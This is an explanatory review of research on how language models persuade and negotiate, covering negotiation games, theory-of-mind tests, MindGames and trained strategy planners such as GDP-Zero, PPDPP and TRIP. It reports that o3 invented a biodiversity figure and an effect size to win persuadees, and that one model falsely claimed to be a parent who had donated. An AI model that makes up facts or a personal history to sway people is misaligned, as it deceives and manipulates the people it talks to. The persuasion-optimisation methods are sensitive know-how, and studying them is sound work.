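People may therefore need something that looks like a reason to be persuaded, while some models need only more text. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared language models' everyday replies with human ones and found that the models relied mostly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people used more emotion and social pressure. A reply in the models' style may still be unsound, so its success with readers doesn't show that sound reasoning persuaded them.

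### Why reasoning helps in negotiation games

Reasoning produced much larger gains in the negotiation games studied by Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*. Two copies of the same model played each other in English, German and Italian, with reasoning either on or off. There were three games:

- In Deal or No Deal, the players divided a set of items that each of them valued differently.
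- In Clean Up, each player saw only its own grid of objects, and the two had to make their grids identical.
- In Air Balloon Survival, the players chose which items to keep on a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the quality of the outcome with the share of games that the players finished without breaking the rules. Reasoning raised GPT-5's average score across games and languages from 61.1 to 92.5, Claude 4's from 62.6 to 86.6, and Qwen-3's from 19.0 to 75.0. Llama 3.3 70B was the one clear exception. Its score fell from 35.7 to 15.1, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model.

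For GPT-5, reasoning made the games almost four times as expensive to run. (The abstract describes GPT-5's gain as 31.4 per cent and the added cost as nearly 400 per cent. The gain is really 31.4 points, or about half of the starting score, and a cost four times as high is an increase of 300 per cent.)

Why would reasoning help so much here and so little in arguing for wrong exam answers? One likely reason is that the games have explicit payoffs, which give a reasoning model something to calculate. Each player knows exactly what every item is worth to it. In the balloon game it also knows the weights, and it has to find the best combination out of as many as 35 items. The English results for two of the models show how uneven the gains were:

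| Game | GPT-5 without reasoning | GPT-5 with reasoning | Claude 4 without reasoning | Claude 4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 32.3 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| Clean Up | 75.2 | 99.8 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| Air Balloon Survival | 80.1 | 98.0 | 26.2 | 83.8 |

Claude 4 fits the arithmetic explanation, since it gained little in the simpler game of dividing a few items but a lot in the game with the most arithmetic. GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Some of the improvement may come from following the rules more carefully. In Deal or No Deal, a player that breaks the format cannot try again.

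The games are also quite unlike persuasion because they reward the two players mostly for doing well together. In an example from Hakimov and colleagues, players A and B divide one book, two hats and two balls. The book is worth nothing to A and 6 to B, each hat is worth 1 to either player, and each ball is worth 4 to A and 1 to B. They agree that A gets both balls and a hat, for a total of 9, and B gets the book and the other hat, for a total of 7.

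Suppose A had talked B out of that second hat. A would then have 10 and B would have 6. The total would still be 16, and neither player could gain without the other losing. Depending on the version, the game is scored on one or the other of these criteria, so persuading B would not have changed the score. Players improve the score by telling each other what they value and then working out the best split. When they share a goal, they have every reason to answer honestly, so the hidden information soon comes out.

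Some evidence suggests that reasoning matters less to who gets the larger share of a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 720 simulated supply-chain negotiations by GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, all of which ended in a deal. Higher effort shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, but it didn't change how the buyer and seller divided the gains. If higher effort helped both sides equally, the division would also stay the same, so a better test of persuasive skill would give the extra effort to only one side.

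*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, a general-purpose reasoner run at a high reasoning setting, with a mid-sized model trained to bargain, with its economic gains as the reward. On new cases, the trained model earned more than twice the reward GPT-5.4 did. The payoffs here were explicit too, so explicit payoffs don't guarantee that a strong general reasoner will do best.

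This result is probably the best evidence from negotiation for the comparison claim. It also confirms the objection about checkable tasks with hidden information, because training on bargaining itself, with a reward that a program can compute, taught a model to bargain and even to use persuasive language.

### Whether more reasoning helps a model read people

Reasoning might still make a model more persuasive indirectly, by helping it work out what the persuadee thinks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on three tests of theory of mind. The reasoning models scored higher in all five comparisons on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states, but lower in all five on ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters. On HiToM, which asks about nested beliefs (such as where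 Anna thinks Ben thinks the ball is), they scored lower in three of the five.

OpenAI's o3 did worse on HiToM when it reasoned more, answering 83.8 per cent of the questions correctly at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 per cent at its highest. Reasoning effort made almost no difference on the other two tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex social problems.

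Some of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM may instead have come from running out of space before it could answer. Where a model's settings allowed it, the researchers limited each output to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Running out of space would also explain why cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer often improved the results. Modest amounts of reasoning did seem to help. When the researchers asked the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, its HiToM score rose from 66.5 to 72.3 per cent.

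*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to persuasion, built from 200 discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each discussion, one reply had changed the poster's mind and another had not. The model read the original post and both replies, then had to pick the successful one and predict what the poster would believe, feel and intend after reading each reply.

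The researchers ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, accuracy at picking the successful reply fell from 76 to 73 per cent for the largest model and from 75 to 73 for the middle one, but rose from 64 to 66.5 for the smallest. Three percentage points is only six discussions out of 200, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Reasoning clearly seemed to help only with predicting emotions, where the largest model improved from 41 to 48.75 per cent but the smallest gained nothing.

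The models in Zamani and colleagues' study judged replies but never wrote their own, so the study didn't test persuasion directly. A model could recognise a good reply and still be unable to write one. The results do suggest that turning on reasoning doesn't make a model much better at judging what will persuade a particular person.

Reasoning can also make a model miss what people imply. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning led most of the tested models to read "some", "or" or both more literally, though it didn't have the same effect on other kinds of implied meaning. If the woman in the charity example says that some charities are honest, most listeners will gather that she doubts the rest. A strictly literal reader takes her to mean "at least some, and perhaps all", and misses the objection that a persuader most needs to answer.

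What a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that requiring a small model to write out its reasoning in a set structure didn't by itself improve its negotiating. The researchers then trained the model on demonstrations by GPT-5.2, in which each move came with an inference about the other party and a prediction of how that party would respond. The model then understood its counterparts and negotiated better, although the training hadn't rewarded it for good deals.

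## Finding out what the other person knows and wants

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking people to predict what a character in a story will do. In the best-known version, the false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Language models can pass written versions of this test, although small changes to the story often make them fail.

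*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* points out that a test-taker can pass the Sally-Anne test without thinking about what Sally believes, by applying the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The test-taker is also only a spectator, who is told everything relevant about Sally and doesn't have to change her mind.

A persuader has to do more than predict behaviour. In the charity example, the model has to find out whether the woman distrusts the charity or is short of money before it can choose what to say. This takes planning theory of mind. Someone could predict Sally's behaviour perfectly and still not think to ask the woman about her reasons.

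### How MindGames works

MindGames tests planning theory of mind with a game played by text chat. The persuader and the persuadee discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the persuadee knows five.

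The persuadee likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute. A proposal gains a point for each effect the persuadee welcomes and loses one for each effect it dislikes. Unknown effects count as zero, and the persuadee picks the proposal with the highest score.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the persuadee likes safety and public trust but dislikes fast development.

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust |
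|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raises | Lowers (persuadee doesn't know) | Lowers |
| B | No effect | Lowers (persuadee doesn't know) | Raises (persuadee doesn't know) |
| C | Raises | Raises (persuadee doesn't know) | No effect |

The persuadee's scores then depend on what the persuader reveals:

| Facts revealed | A | B | C | Persuadee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its earlier choice in a tie) |
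| A slows development and C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The researchers built the games so that the persuader wins by stating two particular facts and loses by stating none or all of them. The persuader can't pick the two facts without knowing what the persuadee values. If this persuadee liked fast development, the same two facts would lower A to −1 and raise C to 2.

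In the *revealed* version of the game, the persuader's screen shows what the persuadee knows and values, so one well-chosen message can win. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to ask the persuadee for this information.

With three proposals, a lucky persuader might seem to have a one-in-three chance, but the real chance is much lower. Suppose a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some. It wins if both useful facts come up and neither of the two harmful ones does. The probability is

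P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

Here (7/9)ⁿ is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts every time, and the bracketed term is the chance that both useful facts appear among the other seven. With six draws the overall chance is 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5 per cent, and no other number of draws gives a higher one. The researchers compared success rates with a rounder figure of 10 per cent in the experiment with a scripted persuadee, and with 7.5 per cent in the two experiments with human persuadees.

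### A persuadee that answers only when asked

The scripted persuadee is a program. GPT-4o classifies each incoming message by whether it reveals a fact or asks what the persuadee knows or wants, and the program sends a standard reply. The program answers questions truthfully and treats every fact it receives as true, but it never offers information unasked and ignores all rhetoric.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65 per cent of the revealed games against this program and 6 per cent of the hidden ones, which is no better than chance. Human persuaders won 22 per cent of the revealed games and 29 per cent of the hidden ones. Each figure comes from about 200 games, and 124 people took part. So o3 won about three times as often as people when it had to work out which facts to reveal but didn't have to collect the information itself.

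In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the persuadee knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, enough that they often included a harmful one.

Two published conversations illustrate the difference. In one, a successful human persuader first asked the program what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked, and then compared two proposals. In another hidden game, o3 opened by praising its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust. It did not ask how the program valued these effects until its fourth message. The program replied that it disliked both effects, and o3 argued that faster progress was good for everyone. o3 later claimed that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, although the game does not specify the size of any effect.

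The human results also call for caution. Some participants won every game and others won none, and seeing the persuadee's knowledge and values didn't help people. A persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions. The 29 per cent shows that some people can do this, but it is probably a poor estimate of how well people do it in ordinary life.

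*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* reports an earlier set of games played by five models. Of the two reasoning models, o1-preview won 78 per cent of the revealed games and DeepSeek-R1 about 70 per cent. The three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and two Llama models, won at most 20 per cent. In the hidden games, all five did about equally badly. The comparison is between different models, not one model with its reasoning switched on and off, but reasoning seems to have helped a great deal with calculating which facts would work and hardly at all with getting the information needed for the calculation.

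The models' timing was also poor. In its first message of a hidden game, o1-preview revealed about 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20 per cent after three and 29 per cent after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight, so they gained almost nothing from the extra messages.

### People in place of the program

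The researchers then replaced the program with people. In the role-play experiment, each persuadee received a set of values and could earn a dollar by choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the last experiment, persuadees kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could also try to change what persuadees cared about.

| Persuadee | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
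|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

In the hidden games, o3 went from 6 per cent to about half, and it did so while asking far fewer questions. These are the averages per hidden game:

| Persuadee | o3: questions | o3: facts revealed | Humans: questions | Humans: facts revealed |
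|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People playing assigned values | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The experiments with human persuadees are much smaller than the one with the program. The researchers planned 200 games for each combination of persuader and version, lowered the target to 100 when too many participants dropped out, and then excluded every game in which the persuadee's opening choice didn't fit their values. The exclusions removed half of the completed role-play games and 61 per cent of those in which people kept their own values. Three-quarters of o3's games with people who kept their own values were removed, so its 94 per cent is 17 wins out of 18. Losing so many games also suggests that the survey didn't capture people's values very well.

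With some games excluded, o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden games could be due to chance. When the researchers put the excluded games back, its lead among people with their own values became statistically significant, but the benefit it got from seeing the persuadee's knowledge and values was no longer significant. It is therefore fairly safe to say that o3 persuaded people at least as well as the human persuaders did, but it is much less clear whether it first needed to know anything about the people it was persuading.

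### Replaying the conversations

To find out what had persuaded people, the researchers worked out what the scripted program would have chosen given the facts revealed in each conversation. In the hidden role-play games, people accepted o3's proposal in 51 per cent of conversations, but the program would have accepted it in only 2 per cent. For human persuaders, the figures were 34 and 2 per cent. Even in the revealed games, o3 would have persuaded the program only 17 per cent of the time, while it persuaded people 66 per cent of the time.

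This comparison is a little unfair to the persuaders. Someone who hears "okay, I'm good with C" has no reason to supply the fact that the program would still need. The replay is therefore a better measure of how little it took to persuade people than of what the persuaders could have done. Other people had won 29 per cent of their hidden games against the actual program.

The persuadees were not simply gullible either. In the role-play games, they made the same choice as the program 61 per cent of the time. In another 20 per cent, they chose differently, but their choice scored just as well on what they had heard. This is partly because the program keeps its earlier choice in a tie, while a person may go along with the persuader if they lose nothing by it. In the remaining 19 per cent, the person's choice was better for them than the program's, judged by all nine facts.

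The example above shows how that can happen. With every fact known, C is worth 0 to the persuadee and A is worth 1. A persuadee who switches from C to A because the persuader sounds well informed gains a point without learning why A is better. Trusting the persuader can be sensible in this game, and a persuader can benefit from that trust without knowing anything about the persuadee.

A model can also abuse that trust. In a published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a persuadee who cared about marine life that its proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent, and it won the game. o3 had made the number up, because the game specifies only whether each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect the health of marine ecosystems. The program would have ignored the invented detail, which may partly explain why its choices differ from people's.

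The researchers' own suggestion is that o3 won by flooding the conversation with information. Their data give this only limited support, because within each experiment the number of different facts revealed had no clear link with success once they took account of who the persuader was. (Larger studies have better evidence on the quantity of information.)

### Does o3 lack a model of other minds?

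The researchers conclude that people have a causal model of other minds, meaning they understand how beliefs and wants produce choices. They think o3 instead relies on learned associations between situations and arguments. Other possible explanations they name include weak planning over several steps and a persuadee that behaves unlike a normal conversation partner.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* provides the most useful evidence on planning, because it compares different instructions for the hidden version of the game. With the default instructions, o1-preview won about 20 per cent of games. A hint to ask about the persuadee's preferences led it to ask more questions but not to win more often. Given an example of a well-played game, it won 60 per cent. When it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80 per cent, about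 as often as in the revealed version.

Even with that menu, o1-preview had to remember the answers, work out which facts would help and decide when to stop asking. So it could carry out the plan but failed to start it unprompted. This is evidence against a general weakness in planning, but also against the researchers' preferred explanation, because a persuader with no idea how beliefs and wants lead to choices shouldn't gain much from a menu. The models without reasoning fit that description better. The changed instructions got them to ask many more questions, in some cases about everything in every game, but they won no more often.

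The researchers would reply that knowing when to ask is part of having a theory of mind. That definition is reasonable, and much of the disagreement depends on whether one accepts it. On a narrower definition, o1-preview had most of the ability but often didn't use it. The distinction matters to developers of persuasive agents because they can correct a failure to use an ability with a menu or an example. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers played only 20 games with each change and didn't repeat the changes with o3.

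The persuadee was a program that never volunteered information, which probably explains part of o3's failure. Models learn mostly from conversations with people, who do volunteer it. Someone who asks what plan A will do for technological progress, for example, reveals a gap in her knowledge and something she may care about. But the human persuaders faced the same program and responded by asking more questions.

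Volunteered information can't easily explain all of o3's success with people, either. If o3 had used it to choose the right facts, those facts should have worked on the program in more than 2 per cent of the replays, even allowing for conversations that ended early. Some of what worked on people must have had no effect on the program.

Classification errors are a smaller worry. The researchers checked 74 messages by hand and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact. These misses would have made the program harder for everyone to persuade, though not necessarily equally.

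These experiments are better evidence that people can be persuaded without planning theory of mind than that o3 lacks it. The replays support the claim about people for both human and model persuaders. The claim about o3 rests mainly on one game with a very unusual partner, and a closely related model did well at that game with some help.

### Later models

Neither MindGames paper tests anything newer than o3, which is now several generations old. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat later models on a related skill. It reverses the Sally story, so that the model has to arrange events to give a character a particular belief. For example, to make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model can have her watch the clock being put there, send her out of the room and then remove the clock. Harder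 tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 about 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34 per cent. Two older and smaller Claude models completed almost none. The 40 human participants, all of whom had passed two simple screening tasks, scored between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their results also varied less than GPT-5's between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

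Slater and colleagues paired each task with ordinary questions about a finished story that involved the same beliefs. GPT-5 completed 74 tasks for which it got the questions wrong, and failed 62 for which it got them right. Its quiz answers therefore barely predicted which beliefs it could bring about, and the quiz underestimated the model about as often as it overestimated it. This is a good reason to distrust quizzes as a measure of planning.

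However, these tasks don't test whether a model can find out what someone else knows and wants, which o3 found hardest. The model decides where the characters go and controls everything they see, and they never speak, so it has nothing to ask about. This makes the tasks more like the revealed version of MindGames, where o3 already did well. GPT-5's success shows that a model can plan changes in what others believe, but not whether GPT-5, or any of the stronger models since, would ask a silent persuadee the right questions.

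### Reading a persuasive conversation from outside

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the quiz format again, but with questions about persuasion instead of marbles and boxes. It contains 525 conversations written by language models, on subjects from education to technology, with multiple-choice questions about what each party wants, believes and intends at each turn. In one conversation, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. The questions cover how likely Alice is to join the tour, what Bob thinks of her attitude, and what he will try next.

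The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight models overall, and for three graduate students. The "step by step" column shows GPT-4o's results when it was told to reason before answering.

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the persuader wants | 98.8 | 96.5 | 100 |
| How willing the persuadee is | 50.1 | 68.7 | 84.6 |
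| What the persuader thinks of the persuadee's attitude | 89.5 | 83.6 | 92.3 |
| What the persuadee thinks of the persuader's attitude | 80.0 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| What the persuader intends with a message | 46.0 | 46.1 | 78.0 |
| What the persuadee intends with a message | 88.8 | 87.5 | 94.5 |
| What strategy the persuader will use next | 73.0 | 77.1 | 86.8 |
| Whether a strategy is effective | 97.6 | 95.9 | 97.8 |

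GPT-4o was nearly perfect at identifying what the persuader wanted, which stays the same throughout a conversation, but much worse at judging the persuadee's willingness, which changes. Most of the models' mistakes about willingness came in the middle of conversations, when the persuadee was wavering and the persuader most needed to know how willing they were.

Step-by-step reasoning had uneven effects. It raised GPT-4o's score on the persuadee's willingness by almost 19 points but lowered InternLM-2.5-7B's from 71 to 51 per cent. Most models got somewhat better at predicting the next strategy. Yu and colleagues also counted the conversations in which a model answered every question about willingness correctly. By this measure, GPT-4o fell from 19 to 7 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, even though it answered more of the individual willingness questions correctly. People scored 61 per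 cent.

The quiz's design may partly explain the gap on the persuader's intentions. Its answers come from a scheme that matches each persuasion strategy to one of six intentions, but a message can easily serve two at once, which may be why even the students scored only 78 per cent. That score also comes from only three people, all computer science students. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model only observes the dialogue and doesn't take part in it.

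### Learning about someone who needs advice

In *Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders had to learn about the other person in something closer to an everyday conversation. Each persuadee played a character facing a dilemma, such as whether to become vegan, go to graduate school or buy an electric car. The persuader, either a person or GPT-4, knew nothing about the character and had instructions to find the argument most likely to appeal to that person, asking questions if necessary.

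Questions that could reveal something new about the persuadee made up 18 per cent of human persuaders' sentences and 3 per cent of GPT-4's. One character, Ethan, was a schoolteacher with two children and a moderate income who was considering an electric car. The human persuader asked about his finances. GPT-4 asked him no questions and talked about running costs, government incentives and durability.

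The researchers also had GPT-4 reconstruct the character from what the persuadee said, to check how much each conversation had revealed. The reconstructions from conversations with human persuaders were closer to the original on all three topics, though only slightly for electric cars.

GPT-4 was still more persuasive than the human persuaders. Persuadees rated, from 1 to 10, how likely their character was to take the step. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.1 points after a conversation with GPT-4 and 0.5 after one with a person, though with only 42 conversations, that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 also wrote about four times as much as the human persuaders and gave far more practical help, such as naming car brands or suggesting where to look for a used car.

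Both kinds of persuader tended to be less persuasive in conversations with a larger share of such questions. Chockkalingam and colleagues suggest that human persuaders, who typed only a sentence or two at a time, had less room for practical help when they asked more questions. This can't explain the result for GPT-4, which had no trouble writing more. Perhaps doubtful persuadees prompted more questions, and the questions themselves did no harm.

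## Adapting to different people over many turns

After finding out what someone knows and wants, a persuader still has to fit its arguments or strategy to that person, which is called *tailoring*. What works on one person may fail on the next. Asking for ten cents suits the woman in the charity example, but it won't help persuade someone who has money to spare and distrusts large charities after reading about a scandal.

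Zhang and colleagues use seven categories of resistance to a donation request. People may attack the charity's credibility, argue that giving is someone else's responsibility, prefer to choose their own causes, ask for information (sometimes to stall), plead hardship, put off deciding or flatly refuse. One conversation can contain several of these, partly because what the persuader says provokes them. In one example, a simulated persuadee argued that richer people should give. The persuader asked how much the persuadee spent each day on extras such as coffee, and the persuadee replied that it had children to support.

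A longer conversation gives a persuader more chances to adjust, but it also makes it harder to learn from experience. Any donation comes at the end, so if someone gives after eight messages, the persuader can't tell whether the third message won them over or nearly lost them. The persuader can repeat the conversation with only that message changed in simulation but not in real life, which is why most of the methods researchers have tried depend on simulation.

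With real people, the closest substitute is to measure their views more often. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rate their support for a proposition after every message they receive, in conversations of up to ten messages a side. The ratings can show when someone's view changed, but they can miss the influence of a message that has no immediate effect and makes a later one work.

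### Choosing the next move

A *strategy planner* is a component that chooses the persuader's next move based on the conversation so far. It picks from a fixed list of labels, such as "emotional appeal" or "ask about past donations". A program turns the label into an instruction, and the language model writes a message that follows it.

A planner can't just copy human persuaders, because they make different moves in similar situations. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) trained and prompted several models to predict the persuader's next move in the PersuasionForGood conversations. The best models were right only 18 to 25 per cent of the time.

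The simplest planner is a prompt that tells the language model to analyse the conversation and choose a strategy before it writes. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) gave such a prompt a longer and more detailed list of strategies. Annotators preferred the results to those from the original list in 72.5 per cent of comparisons, and the new list seemed to help most with the persuadees who were least willing to donate at the start. Prompting needs no training, but the plan is limited by the model's existing judgement, and the model usually plans only its next message.

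Yu, Chen and Yu's own system, GDP-Zero, looks further ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible move. A single language model suggests moves, writes both the persuader's messages and the persuadee's replies, and estimates how well the persuasion is going. To get the estimate, the program adds a direct request for a donation to the simulated conversation, samples the persuadee's answer ten times, and scores each answer from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation.

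There are too many continuations to imagine them all, so the program favours moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, n is how often the program has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves together. Suppose the program has tried a logical appeal six times, with an average score of 0.3, and a small request three times, with an average of 0.2. The logical appeal gets 0.3 + 3/7, or about 0.73, and the small request gets 0.2 + 3/4, or 0.95, so the program explores the small request next. When the search ends, it uses the move it has tried most often. It also imagines up to three versions of each exchange, so that one implausible reply doesn't distort everything that follows.

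GDP-Zero's search is slow. With 50 simulations per message, ChatGPT, used as the judge, chose its messages over unplanned ones 59 per cent of the time, but each message took more than 12 minutes. Ten simulations took 36 seconds and gave no advantage with the same settings, though a setting that encouraged wider exploration raised the figure to 58 per cent. Crowdworkers who talked to the system rated it 4.3 out of 5 for increasing their intention to donate, compared with 3.8 for ChatGPT without planning, and found it less manipulative. Their average probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 40 people in each group.

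*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moves the slow part of planning into training. Its planner, PPDPP, is a small language model that only has to read the conversation and name a move. It first learns to imitate moves that people made in recorded dialogues. Then two large models simulate new conversations, with PPDPP choosing the moves for one side, and a third model judges whether that side has reached its goal. Reinforcement learning makes the successful moves more likely.

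PPDPP was tested on bargaining, emotional support and tutoring, but not on persuasion. In emotional support, imitation alone gave a success rate of 73 per cent, lower than the 77 per cent for ChatGPT without a planner. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 85 per cent. In bargaining, reinforcement learning got the buyer better prices but reduced the share of conversations that ended in a deal from 66 to 61 per cent. A rival method, which prompted a model for expert advice before every message, did well in the first few turns and then fell behind.

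### Rewarding a whole conversation

Zhang and colleagues adapted this kind of training to charity conversations. The planner gets a reward of +1 if the persuadee agrees to donate and −1 if ten turns pass without agreement. Each turn before the last costs 0.1, to discourage long conversations. The total that training assigns to the move at turn *t* is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the final turn *T*:

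R(*t*) = r(*t*) + r(*t* + 1) + … + r(*T*)

(The actual formula also discounts slightly by turn, which changes the totals here by less than 0.001.) Here is a four-turn version of the charity example:

| Turn | Persuader's move | Reward | Total from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether she knows the charity | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Cites the share of income that reaches children | −0.1 | 0.8 |
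| 3 | Says more about overheads, although she has just mentioned her rent | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Asks for ten cents, and she agrees | +1 | 1.0 |

The whole conversation scores 0.7. The third message was unnecessary, but it gets more credit than the useful second one because it came closer to the success. Training can correct this only by comparing many conversations. Asking for ten cents at turn 3 would have scored 1.0 instead of 0.9, so over time the planner should learn to skip the extra remark about overheads.

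The penalty also gives the planner a reason to ask early, even when it could build trust first. Agreement on the tenth turn gives a total reward of only 0.1. A conversation that fails gets −1.9, so waiting is still better if it is the only way to succeed.

### Training against many kinds of people

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed how unevenly PPDPP worked across people. They had GPT-3.5 play 300 persuadees, which combined five personality traits with four decision-making styles, and told it to use the seven kinds of resistance. After each turn, they asked the persuadee whether it would be interested in donating. They counted a yes as success, which is generous because many people in PersuasionForGood agreed to donate and then gave nothing.

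PPDPP persuaded 32 per cent of the persuadees overall. By persona, its success rate ranged from 12 per cent for those high in neuroticism or with a "directive" decision style to 53 per cent for those with a "behavioural" style. With the directive group, it did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 without a planner. The persona labels may not match real personalities closely. For instance, PPDPP persuaded only 18 per cent of the agreeable persuadees, although one would expect agreeable people to be among the easiest to persuade to donate.

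Their remedy, TRIP, changes the planner in two ways. Before each move, a language model infers what the persuadee wants and what it is likely to say next, and the planner reads this along with the conversation. The planner also trains against 40 varied simulated persuadees instead of one. These are the results for the same 300 persuadees:

| Method | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 9% | 10.0 |
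| Prompt to analyse, then choose a strategy | 18% | 9.9 |
| GDP-Zero's tree search | 25% | 9.7 |
| PPDPP | 32% | 9.2 |
| TRIP | 55% | 8.5 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested each change on its own:

| What the planner reads | Trained against one persuadee | Trained against 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 32% | 51% |
| The conversation and the inferred mental state | 44% | 55% |

Training with a variety of persuadees made a bigger difference than inferring the persuadee's mental state. Inferring the mental state added 12 points for a planner trained with only one persuadee, but 4 points for one trained with 40. The 4-point gain amounts to 12 persuadees out of 300 and could be due to chance. Perhaps a planner that trains with many kinds of people learns to recognise them from the conversation itself.

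Some of TRIP's lead probably comes from training that resembled the test. Zhang and colleagues built the 40 training persuadees in much the same way as the 300 test persuadees, whereas PPDPP had trained against a simulated persuadee with no assigned personality. TRIP also beat PPDPP in conversations with 20 crowdworkers, which is some evidence that the gain holds with real people, though the group was small.

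There is some evidence that TRIP tailored its strategy to the persona. It was the only one of six agents whose sequences of moves differed more between personas than within the same persona. These differences were measured as distances on a map where each point represented the sequence of moves in one conversation. The method used to draw the map can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

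Choosing a suitable strategy doesn't guarantee a good message. In one conversation, the planner chose an emotional appeal, but the language model mostly wrote about the charity's reputation and its hundred years of work. In another, the planner chose a personal story for a persuadee with children to support, and the model falsely claimed to be a parent who had given $100.

### Hidden profiles in Ψ-Bench

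Newer language models word their messages much better than GPT-3.5 did, but Ψ-Bench, published in June 2026, suggests that they still have trouble tailoring those messages to each person. Han and colleagues tested ten models in three scenarios. In 500 debates, the persuader tries to change an opinion taken from the ChangeMyView forum. In 90 counselling sessions, it tries to help a distressed client think more positively. In 100 other conversations, it makes an everyday request, such as asking for a lift to the airport.

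The simulated persuadee speaks first, and then each side sends three messages. Its hidden profile includes occupation, hobbies, political views and tone of speech. A *model judge*, a language model used in place of a human rater, scores each conversation on a nine-point scale for quality, tailoring and effect on the persuadee.

Scores for quality were mostly above 7, but average scores for effect ranged from 4.05, for the small model Qwen3-8B, to 5.79, for GPT-5.1. The models' ranking varied a lot between scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score for effect in debates, at 5.89, but scored only 3.66 on everyday requests, below Qwen3-8B's 4.12.

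Han and colleagues wrote stubbornness into every profile. In the debates, for example, they instructed the persuadee to hold its position firmly and not to accept other people's views easily. The low scores therefore don't show that these models would fail with real people, and the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the absolute scores.

In the most important comparison, the persuader saw the persuadee's full profile and had to plan around it. This helped all ten models in the debates. The average score for tailoring rose by 41 per cent and the score for effect by 18.24 per cent, or roughly 0.9 points on the nine-point scale. (With real people, the gain from tailoring appears to be small.)

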